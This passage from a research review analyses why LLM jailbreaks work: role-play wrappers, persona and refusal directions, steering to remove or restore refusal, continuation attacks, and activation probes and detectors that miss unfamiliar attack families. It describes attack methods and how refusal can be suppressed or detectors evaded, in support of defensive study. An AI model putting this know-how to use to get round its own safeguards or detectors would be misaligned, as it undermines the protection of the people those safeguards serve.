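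The original measurements also have a confound, because the unwrapped prompts began with a standard system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant and the wrapped prompts did not. For Llama and the Qwen models, the measured change therefore combines the effects of adding the wrapper and removing the message. Gemma's chat format doesn't accept system messages, so neither kind of prompt had one, and Gemma still scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant-start tokens. The pattern can therefore arise without the confound, but its size in the other models is less certain.

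### Persona, scenario and instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues next divided each wrapper into three parts. The persona gives the model an identity and an assignment. The scenario introduces the request as an event in the story. The instructions come last and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts with the same system-message policy.

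| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

These are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and all four wrappers. Each part had little effect alone, but any two together had a large effect. The persona–scenario and scenario–instructions pairs led to almost the same refusal rate, but the rate of harmful answers was 15 percentage points higher with scenario–instructions. With persona–scenario, the difference was mostly made up of responses that neither refused nor gave useful help.

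With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

The 12.4 points understate the persona's contribution, because there was limited room left for an increase when it was added. In the three-model figures, the persona added 3.7 points to a bare request, 24.5 when the instructions were present, 31.2 when the scenario was present, and 14.4 when both were. Averaging over all six possible orders of assembling the wrapper is fairer, and attributes about 15 of the total 66.3-point rise to the persona, 24 to the scenario and 27 to the instructions.

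The persona figure is also the most sensitive to errors in judging. The judge marked about 16% of the responses as uncertain. Even if all the uncertain and ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario would still have raised the rate by at least 9.9 points and the instructions by at least 17.9. Depending on how those labels were wrong, the persona's effect could have been anything from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Errors that extreme are unlikely, but the researchers report no representative human check of the labels.

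### What the small persona effect means for a rewritten self

These role-play wrappers kept most of their effect without the sentences that say who the model is. Prompts with only the scenario and the instructions produced harmful answers 65.8% of the time, more than four-fifths of the rate for the complete wrapper. The wrappers therefore probably don't work mainly by giving the model a new self.

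This is fairly strong evidence that a role-play jailbreak doesn't need an explicit new identity, but weaker evidence that the model's character plays no part. A prompt that describes a military exercise and asks for a report on it implies a kind of author, and the model may take on that author's voice without being told to. The shorter prompt also still involves role-play, because its remaining instructions ask for a simulation.

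The choice of role also matters. Lu and colleagues found that the characters nearest the Assistant included evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Analysts and historians are similar professionals, so adopting one of those roles may shift the model only slightly. Projecting these prompts onto the Assistant Axis would be an easy way to check, but nobody seems to have done it. Qin and colleagues compared heroes with villains and found that identity had a large effect. The ship's cook falls somewhere between a consultant and a villain, and his prompt might depend on its persona more than the colonel's does.

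### Restoring a refusal by editing the activations

The scores show only a correlation with failed refusals. To test whether the activations at the assistant-start tokens affect whether the model refuses, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them before the model began to write.

In an edit they call repair, the researchers add back the part of the gap that the wrapper removed. In the two-dimensional example, the reference was (4, 0) and the gap inside the wrapper was (0.4, 0.3), so the repair vector is (3.6, −0.3). They added such a vector, at various strengths, when the model was given harmful prompts it had not been refusing, and they left the prompts unchanged.

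With the best settings, Llama went back to refusing 100% of these requests under every wrapper on both test sets. On AdvBench, Gemma refused between 92.3% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 refused between 71.1% and 100%. For Qwen3, the repair restored almost every refusal under the security-exercise wrapper but raised the refusal rate by only 0.2 percentage points under the military one.

They also did the reverse, subtracting the component along the reference direction from the model's activations on harmful requests without a wrapper. In the most affected case, the model failed to refuse 96.8% of them. A strength of 1 removes the component, and anything greater pushes the activation to the opposite side. The best results came from strengths of 2 to 3.

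These figures show that the assistant-start activations can control refusal, but probably less well than the figures suggest, because the researchers tested the vectors on the same requests they used to build them and reported the best of many layers and strengths. They treat this experiment as a search for promising layers.

A later experiment used separate requests for building and testing the vectors. The researchers averaged the activations with and without a given part of the wrapper, then shifted the activations of new prompts towards the average without it. They applied the same edit to harmful and benign requests. The table gives the changes in percentage points for AdvBench prompts that contained the scenario and instructions but no persona, averaged over two wrappers and two layers per model.

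| Model | Scenario edit: harmful answers | Scenario edit: benign refusals | Instructions edit: harmful answers | Instructions edit: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

The scenario edit made Gemma refuse nearly everything, including requests it should answer. This looks much more like a general push towards refusal than a restored ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The instructions edit was more selective in Llama and Qwen3, but its effects varied a good deal around the average. With one combination of wrapper and layer, Llama gave harmful answers slightly more often.

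Some of the benign refusals were more helpful than the answers they replaced. With the military wrapper, Gemma's unedited answers to benign requests were mostly repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% contained useful help. After the scenario edit at one of the layers, Gemma refused all of these requests, but 43.4% of its answers contained something useful, such as a safe alternative.

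When the complete wrapper was present, moving the activations towards their average without the persona lowered the rate of harmful answers by 16.1 points in Gemma but only 3.7 in Llama, and left it nearly unchanged in both Qwen models. Deleting the persona from the text also had a modest effect.

### Three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B

To locate the effect more precisely, Chowdhury and colleagues ran Llama on the same harmful request with and without one part of the security-exercise wrapper. They then used activation patching between these runs on individual attention heads and MLPs at the assistant-start tokens.

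Three heads in layer 15 accounted for much of the scenario's effect. When the researchers replaced their output with what the same heads produced without the scenario, the rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, even though the scenario was still in the prompt. For the instructions, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 caused the largest reduction, 33.3 points. Replacing the output of a group of three heads in layer 12 reduced the rate by 29.5 points. Random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers, with none of the selected heads, did not have comparable effects.

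Copying in the other direction worked less well. Taking the three layer-15 heads' output from a prompt with the scenario and copying it into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by 20.5 points. The equivalent test of the layer-12 heads, using the instructions instead of the scenario, raised them by only 1.2 points. The wrapper's effect seems to depend on these heads, but they seem unable to reproduce all of it on their own.

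The researchers suspected that the layer-15 heads respond to whether the model is asked to carry out an activity or analyse it. When they copied the heads' output between prompts that differed in this respect, the rate of harmful answers changed, but it also changed when they copied between two differently worded instructions to analyse. The heads are therefore sensitive to wording, and what they represent is unknown.

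Attempts to trace a path through the later layers also failed. Replacing the MLP together with the heads for the instructions reduced harmful answers by 53.1 points on 32 requests, more than replacing either alone. But holding the heads at their original output did not weaken the MLP's effect, so there is no sign that the MLP works through them. The results identify some components that matter in one model under one wrapper, but don't show that these components cause the low score at the assistant-start tokens.

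The final test also reused at least 230 of its 258 requests from earlier analyses that could have influenced which layers the researchers examined. They describe the results as evidence that the effect persists on a different set of requests, which is fair.

### Adding a compliant persona directly

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a persona vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, rather than using a role-play prompt, and measured how refusal changed.

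To build the vector, they wrote eight system prompts telling the model to be compliant and eight telling it to be the opposite. They paired each prompt with 15 questions designed to bring the trait out, such as a request for plain information with no warnings. After discarding responses that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait, they averaged the activations at the last token before the answer for each set, then subtracted the second average from the first.

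Adding this vector at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56.2% of the answers were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly leaking harmful information, and 42.2% counted as real compliance, so much of the fall came from damage to the output. Qwen's refusal rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%, and a quarter of its answers were degenerate even before the intervention.

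The researchers then removed the component along the persona direction, at one layer at a time, to see whether refusal came back.

| Layer of removal | Llama: refusals | Qwen2.5: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| 22, random direction | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li give most weight to the 96.8% at layer 20, but that is the layer where they added the vector. Removing the component along the persona direction there cancels the intervention completely and also removes whatever the model already had along that direction. For example, suppose an activation is (2, 5) and the persona direction is (1, 0). Adding 3 units gives (5, 5), and removing the component then gives (0, 5), the same result as removing it without adding anything first. The result shows that Llama can refuse without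 this component at layer 20, but it is little evidence of how the persona suppresses refusal.

The failure at layer 18 isn't informative either. Removing the component there cannot undo an addition that happens two layers later.

The results at layers 22 and 24 are better evidence. Removing the persona component at layer 22, after two more layers had processed the altered activations, still restored refusals to 85.9%, so what those two layers had done was largely reversible. At layer 24, removal restored only about half of Llama's refusals, so more of the effect had spread to other directions. Removing a random direction had no effect, so disturbing the activations is not enough by itself to bring refusal back.

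Zhong and Li conclude that a persona controls refusal at a late stage, after the model has identified the request as one to refuse. Their other main evidence comes from adding the refusal direction to the steered model. Adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 together to 65.5%. But adding it at layer 14 seems to have caused a different failure, which they acknowledge is possible. The resulting answers were neither refusals nor, by one of their measures, appreciably harmful.

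A vector added at layer 20 can only affect that layer and later ones, so this experiment could only have found a late effect. In the same Llama model, Chowdhury and colleagues found influential components for real role-play wrappers at layers 10, 12 and 15 of 32. Wrappers may therefore act earlier than the added persona does.

The vector may also mostly represent willingness to comply rather than a character, since it comes from prompts that tell the model to be compliant. Zhong and Li computed a version of the Assistant Axis for each model, and their compliant direction was nearly at right angles to it (cosine similarity of about 0.1). Removing the compliant component therefore differs from activation capping, which raises the projection onto the Assistant Axis. The experiment fits the compliance reading better than the self reading.

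### Why two studies disagree about the angle

In Llama, the persona direction points only slightly against the refusal direction. Zhong and Li measured a cosine similarity of −0.18 between the two, where exact opposites would have −1. Adding the persona vector therefore subtracts a little of the refusal direction, but far too little to fully explain these results.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report +0.65 for what sounds like the same measurement in the same model. They mainly asked whether refusal directions exist in models that don't rely on attention, such as Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state updated at each token. They took a refusal direction from Llama and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Removing that direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests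 from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction gave 9.0%. Models with very different designs therefore seem to represent refusal in a similar way.

They obtained a persona direction by taking the difference between a harmful prompt's activations with and without a role-play wrapper. They measured the angle between this direction and the refusal direction both in the residual stream and at what they call the write site, which is the output of part of a layer before it is added to the residual stream.

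| Study | Model | Where measured | Cosine similarity of persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream | −0.18 |
| Zhong and Li | Qwen2.5 7B | Residual stream | −0.28 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream | +0.65 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mistral 7B | Residual stream | +0.74 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output | +0.08 |
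| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mistral 7B | Attention output | −0.11 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Layer output before addition | −0.30 |

The figures are not very stable. A second measurement in Llama's residual stream, made for the comparison with the attention output, gave +0.52 instead of +0.65, which is still far from −0.18.

The two studies compared different prompts, so it isn't a contradiction that one vector points slightly away from refusal and the other points towards it. Zhong and Li's vector is the difference between a compliant character and a non-compliant one. Bosco and Srinivasan's is the difference between a harmful request with a wrapper and the same request without one, so it includes both the character and everything else the wrapper adds, such as its length, vocabulary and talk of ignoring rules.

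The positive sign is still odd, because it means that the wrapper moves the residual stream *towards* the typical harmful request, which should make the model more likely to refuse. The wrappers could simply have failed to prevent a refusal in Llama, where a stronger persona attack succeeded only 1% of the time. But that can't explain the result in Mistral, where the same attack succeeded 97% of the time and the cosine similarity was +0.76. A likelier explanation is that jailbreak text resembles harmful text, and that the refusal direction in the residual stream partly represents this resemblance. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that the text surrounding a request increased the activity of some harm-related heads.

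These results give reason for caution about using "the persona direction" to recognise a jailbreak. A wrapper can raise or lower the projection onto the refusal direction depending on where in the model it is measured, and a vector built from instructions about character may not resemble the change that a jailbreak prompt makes.

### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether they could stop jailbreaks by adding the refusal direction throughout the answer whenever a probe classified the prompt as harmful. On Falcon-Mamba, this lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for an attack that dictates the opening of the answer, but only from 81.5% to 30.0% for persona role-play.

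The answers suggest why. With the added push, 169 of 200 began with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, compared with 13 without the push. In 28 cases, the model then visibly went back to giving the harmful help. The researchers think this happened because the persona was still in the prompt and led the model to resume the role as it wrote. In the AutoDAN example from He and colleagues, the model also refused at first and then gave the requested material.

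On Mistral, the same approach made the role-play attack *more* successful, raising its rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.

The researchers then tried to remove the persona as well. The first column below shows role-play on Falcon-Mamba, with the persona suppressed at a single layer. The second shows the stronger persona attack on Mistral.

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
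| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona had almost no effect alone, but made the push towards refusal much more effective. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly found that the effect of one part of a wrapper depended on the others. The persona result also suggests that a persona jailbreak does at least two things: it weakens the initial refusal, then keeps drawing the model back to the role.

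On Mistral, the combined method worked at the attention output but failed in the residual stream, where the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the angle between the persona and refusal directions. If their cosine similarity is *c*, removing the persona component from a push towards refusal leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of that push in the refusal direction. At the attention output *c* was −0.02, which leaves nearly all of the push, but in the residual stream it was +0.76, which leaves only 42%. That explains a good part of the failure but perhaps not all of it, because strong pushes along the residual-stream direction also made Mistral's output incoherent, and the judge tended to count incoherent text as a successful attack.

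Against ordinary role-play on Mistral, the method only lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. It failed in different ways on the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid model Zamba2. Even the basic refusal push was no better as a defence than the much simpler rule of returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe classifies the prompt as harmful.

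## Do all jailbreaks leave the same signature?

A probe can trigger a fixed refusal only if it detects the attack. Developers can train a probe on known jailbreaks, but attackers can write new ones. If the ship's cook prompt, a gibberish suffix and a request in cipher all change the same thing inside a model, a probe trained on the first might catch the other two. If each changes something different, the probe will probably miss the kinds it wasn't trained on.

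The evidence seems mixed. A vector taken from one type of jailbreak can undo many other types, but probes trained on dozens of types often fail on a new one.

### Undoing one jailbreak with another's vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests and tested them on seven chat models. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average shift that type causes in the activations at a middle layer. They ran each of 282 requests with and without the jailbreak, subtracted the activation without it from the activation with it at the last token of the instruction, and averaged the differences.

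The jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Activations can resemble one another whatever the text, so the researchers also computed two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

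Next, they took 20 successful examples of each type that they hadn't used to build that type's vector, and subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. The attack success rate before the subtraction was 100%, because they chose only successful examples. The table shows the rate afterwards for some of the vectors, averaged over all the types tested on each model, including the type the vector was built from.

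| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Request for a poem | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector of equal length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Three Llama models resisted most of the jailbreaks, so the researchers could test only two or three types on them. When they subtracted the vectors for those types, between 0% and 18% of the attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 85% when they subtracted a random vector.

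Subtracting the vector for a GCG suffix stopped every persona jailbreak in the sample, even though the suffix contains no character or story. A new character is therefore unlikely to be what the two kinds of attack have in common.

However, subtracting a vector might stop an attack without reversing anything the attack did. In every easily jailbroken model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from a direction for harmfulness. Subtracting such a vector therefore shifts the model's representation of the prompt towards harmfulness, and Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction could make models refuse even harmless questions. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Steering towards or away from various behaviours can greatly raise or lower the success of jailbreaks, which they attribute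 to overlap between the steering vectors and the model's representation of refusal.

Worse performance on ordinary questions also suggests that subtracting the vectors affects more than jailbreaks. Qwen, where the subtraction worked best, lost 16 percentage points on a general-knowledge test. The Llama models lost up to 5 points and the others up to 2.8. A useful test would be to subtract the vectors while the model processes harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, and count how many it refuses.

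The reverse experiment is better evidence that the vectors capture something jailbreaks use. When Ball and colleagues added the vectors to the models' activations on plain harmful requests, the models complied much more often than they did with a random vector.

### Is the shared part a lower reading of harm?

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks all reduce the model's perception of harm. They built a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words, then measured how closely activations matched it. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made activations match the direction less closely at the end of the instruction, but the drop was much smaller in MPT.

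The size of the drop in the harm reading was a poor predictor of how often a jailbreak succeeded. Requests for poems lowered the reading more than almost any other type of jailbreak, but on Vicuna 13B they succeeded only 33% of the time. The villainous persona lowered it comparatively little in Qwen and succeeded 96% of the time.

To see how much of the transfer depended on harmfulness, the researchers removed that direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. These are the attack success rates afterwards, averaged over all the vectors:

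| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% |

(The paper also covers two newer Llama models, but it gives them identical averages and standard deviations in the last column despite different samples, which looks like a copying error.)

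Without the harmfulness component, the vectors were much worse at stopping jailbreaks in every model here except MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central shared mechanism, though not the only one. The result could also arise if the subtraction works by pushing the model towards refusal. Removing the part of the vector that does this would then weaken the effect, whatever the jailbreak originally did.

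Like other harm readings taken close to the answer, this one may partly measure refusal. To check for this, Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops remained but were smaller in every easily jailbroken model except MPT, so some of the original drop was probably a drop in refusal.

Removing the harmfulness direction made the jailbreak vectors much less effective at stopping attacks but only slightly less similar to one another. Most of their similarity therefore comes from something other than the part that restores refusals, possibly just the extra text that every jailbreak adds to a request. A detector based on this similarity might pick up that text instead of the change that weakens refusals.

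### Probes that miss unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests. The reported total of 10,800 attempts presumably includes the 300 requests without a jailbreak. They trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would get harmful help. This differs from detecting jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that the model refuses counts as a negative example.

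The study compared linear probes with two nonlinear kinds, a small MLP and a small transformer. Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear probe can learn that one feature matters only when another is absent.

Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the same methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were over 80% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, withheld one at a time from training, and tested the probes on the method they had withheld. The average accuracies were as follows:

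| Model | Linear | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 48% | 51% |

These averages may slightly overstate the probes' accuracy. The paper also gives the share of runs with over 80% accuracy, and those shares are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the figures include an eleventh run with nothing withheld.

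The nonlinear probes were not clearly better than the linear ones on unfamiliar attacks. Averaged over the five models, the linear probes were 59% accurate, the transformers 61% and the MLPs 57%. Probes transferred poorly to these attacks on every model except Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety training.

They conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. To test whether these features affect the model's behaviour, they altered activations on plain harmful requests until the MLP probe predicted success or failure. Compliance averaged 21.0% without this change, 41.0% when they pushed towards success and 4.8% when they pushed towards failure. The features therefore seem to influence compliance, although the experiment doesn't show that each jailbreak method works through them.

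Transfer may also be poor because methods differ greatly in how often they work. On Ministral, for example, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. A probe that only identified the best method could predict success very well without measuring anything about refusal. It would have no learned success rate for a new method, and it could do worse than guessing if the new method resembled a familiar one with a very different rate. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't remove the differences between methods.

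Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature could exist without these probes finding it.

### How both results can be true

Suppose each activation has three coordinates, and a plain harmful request is at (0, 0, 0). The model refuses unless the first coordinate is above 1. Role-play jailbreaks shift the request by (2, 3, 0), and optimised suffixes shift it by (2, 0, 3). Both shifts have the same first component, which stops the refusal, and each also has a larger component that the other lacks.

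Subtracting the role-play vector from a suffix prompt gives (2, 0, 3) − (2, 3, 0) = (0, −3, 3). The first coordinate is back to 0, so the model refuses. A vector from one jailbreak family has undone a jailbreak from the other, as in the experiments by Ball and colleagues. The other two coordinates are unlike those of either kind of jailbreak prompt or of a plain request, which might help explain why steering can damage a model's answers.

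Suppose a developer builds a detector from role-play prompts and plain requests. The detector scores each activation by its dot product with the role-play vector, (2, 3, 0). A role-play prompt scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 and a plain request scores 0, so the developer sets the threshold halfway between them, at 6.5. A suffix prompt scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the detector misses it.

If the two shifts are equally long, this kind of detector catches the average prompt from a new family only when the cosine similarity between them is above 0.5. In the example it is 4/13, or about 0.31. The averages that Ball and colleagues measured, 0.49 to 0.66, are close to 0.5, so a detector built this way from one family would probably catch some other families and miss others.

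Training on more families should help, because averaging shrinks the components specific to each family but leaves the shared one the same size. With three families, the average shift is (2, 1, 1, 1). A familiar prompt scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the threshold is 3.5, and a prompt from a fourth family, which scores 4, is narrowly detected. With two families, the average is (2, 1.5, 1.5) and the threshold is 4.25, so the new prompt is missed.

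Kirch and colleagues trained probes on many more than three methods, and the probes still transferred poorly, so real models are evidently less tidy than the example. One likely reason is that most probes don't simply average. They are trained for accuracy on familiar attacks, which they can achieve by relying on the separate components. Kirch and colleagues also trained their probes to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, while the detector in the example distinguishes attacks from plain requests. If some failed attacks also contain the shared component, it is less useful for predicting success.

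Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, so their results can be roughly compared. In that model, subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced attack success to between 9% and 18%, while linear probes averaged 64% accuracy on withheld methods. The studies did not use the same attacks, but both patterns can evidently occur in one model. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), an earlier version of the vector study, also reported that activation shifts cluster by attack type, as one would expect if each type had a distinctive component alongside a shared one.

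The findings therefore don't conflict. The transfer of jailbreak vectors shows that one intervention can weaken many attacks, but a classifier may not find whatever makes that possible. Tests of complete detectors on unseen attacks show more directly how much this limits detection.

### A jailbreak that needs no character

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied an attack that adds a short phrase inviting the model to carry on writing, without changing the harmful request or the model's character. The model usually refuses when the phrase is inside the user's message, but it is much more likely to continue from the phrase and give harmful help when the phrase comes after the end of that message.

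The two prompts contain the same words in nearly the same order. The phrase comes after the harmful request in both, so the model's activations on the request are identical. A detector that reads only those tokens would give the same score whether or not the attack works. It would catch the attack if it looks for harm, but would be useless if it looks for signs of a jailbreak.

The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They copied each head's output from the jailbroken run into the refused run and selected the heads that most changed the next-token probabilities. Then they set each selected head's output to zero during the attack. They called the head a safety head if this made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if it made the attack succeed less often. The influential heads in Llama were concentrated in layers 15 to 17 and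 25 to 27. Yin and colleagues found that most of the heads other jailbreaks suppress are in earlier layers than these.

Multiplying the output of three heads of either kind by five had opposite effects on the attack success rate in Llama:

| Test set | No change | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
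| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues interpret this as a competition between the model's tendency to continue text, which comes from its original training, and the refusals it learned later. Their method partly builds in this opposition, because they sorted the heads by whether removing them raised or lowered the success rate. Amplifying the heads is a further test, but it doesn't show that a "continuation head" mainly serves to continue text, since the head might promote compliance for some other reason.

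The researchers combined the two interventions, favouring words made more likely by amplifying the safety heads over words made more likely by amplifying the continuation heads. On MaliciousInstruct, this lowered the success rate in Qwen from 68% to 7%. The same procedure with random heads lowered it only to 67%, which makes it less likely that any disturbance would have the same effect.

The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in Llama and Qwen. Both models were tested on a task like the one from Zhao and colleagues, in which the model must give an agreeable answer if a request is harmful. Removing the safety heads in Llama lowered its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that they help it recognise harm. In Qwen, removing them made no difference, but multiplying their output by five lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. They probably push Qwen to refuse,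 which is the wrong answer in this task. A signature found in one model may therefore not apply to another.

The researchers tested only two fairly small models and judged answers of at most 32 tokens, which is enough to show a model starting to comply but leaves little room for detailed help. They did not test role-play. The same competition could contribute to the ship's cook jailbreak, since a story also gives the model something to continue, but that is still speculation.

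### The smallest change that restores a refusal

An average over hundreds of prompts can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduced LOCA, a method to explain why a particular jailbreak succeeded. It searches for a small set of changes to the activations that makes the model refuse again.

LOCA starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak version of it. It matches the tokens of the two prompts by stretching or shrinking the plain request to the length of the jailbreak. Each possible change involves one token and one sparse-autoencoder feature, and replaces the jailbreak's value along that feature's direction with the value from the plain request. Testing every combination would take too long, so LOCA estimates each effect:

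estimated effect = (∇*D* · *v*) × ((*h*(plain) − *h*(jailbreak)) · *v*)

Here *v* is the feature's direction, *h* is the activation at the matched token, and *D* measures how far the model's probabilities for its first output token are from those for the refused request. The first factor is how quickly *D* changes along the feature, and the second is how far the feature's value would move. If *D* falls by 0.2 for each unit and the change is 4 units, the estimated effect is −0.8. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates the estimates for the remaining changes, and repeats.

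The researchers tested LOCA on the attacks from Kirch and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, it restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine and worked reliably only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, adapted for the same task, usually failed even after 20 changes. They averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose all the features at once, so they couldn't account for how one change altered the effect of the next.

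In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers, it relied more on the template tokens that follow the message, and nearly all the tokens it chose were punctuation or template tokens. This is consistent with the earlier finding that much of the refusal signal forms after the request.

Kumar and Ahuja examined an AutoDAN jailbreak prompt that tells Llama it is in a privileged mode for developers and asks about obtaining illegal firearms. At layer 11, two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark. The researchers infer that the prompt suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes. The first weakened a feature for generic text on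 a word telling the model to make things up. The last strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which is hard to reconcile with a return to refusal, and the researchers suspect they misunderstood that feature.

These sets of changes are small, but not necessarily the smallest possible, because LOCA picks the best next change at each step instead of comparing all combinations. It also counts a refusal as restored if the first output token matches that of the original refusal, which can be wrong because models sometimes start to refuse and then comply.

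The main results are averages over many attacks, without separate figures for role-play, suffixes or other families, so they don't establish that different families need different repairs. The explanation for a jailbreak can also depend on which layer researchers examine. The AutoDAN prompt needed two changes at one layer and five mostly different ones at another, so two prompts with different explanations may still work in the same way.

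## How do detectors that read activations work, and how accurate are they?

Different families of jailbreak may change different things inside a model, but one detector can still catch several families if its definition of an attack is broad enough. Some detectors use many labelled jailbreak prompts and flag new prompts that resemble them. Others use no jailbreaks and flag any prompt whose activations look unlike those of ordinary requests. On small open models, both kinds catch many of the attacks in their tests, often with false alarms on only a few percent of plain harmless prompts. There is much less evidence on how often they flag harmless requests inside the wrappers that jailbreaks use.

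### From activations to an alarm

The developer first chooses which layers and tokens to read activations from. When a prompt arrives, the system runs it through the model and records the activations there, usually before the model generates any output. It then reduces these thousands of numbers to one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system might return a fixed refusal, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or alter the rest of the computation.

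Developers usually set the threshold using harmless prompts. If 50 out of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold they choose, the false-positive rate is 5%. The true-positive rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that score above the same threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive rate. The 5% figure applies only to future harmless prompts that resemble the 1,000 tested.

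### Detectors built from known attacks

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes JBShield, a 2025 detector that combines two signals. The first is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second is a direction that separates jailbreak prompts from the plain harmful requests behind them. JBShield reads each signal at the last token of the prompt, at the layer where the two groups' activations differ most, and flags the prompt only when both scores pass their thresholds.

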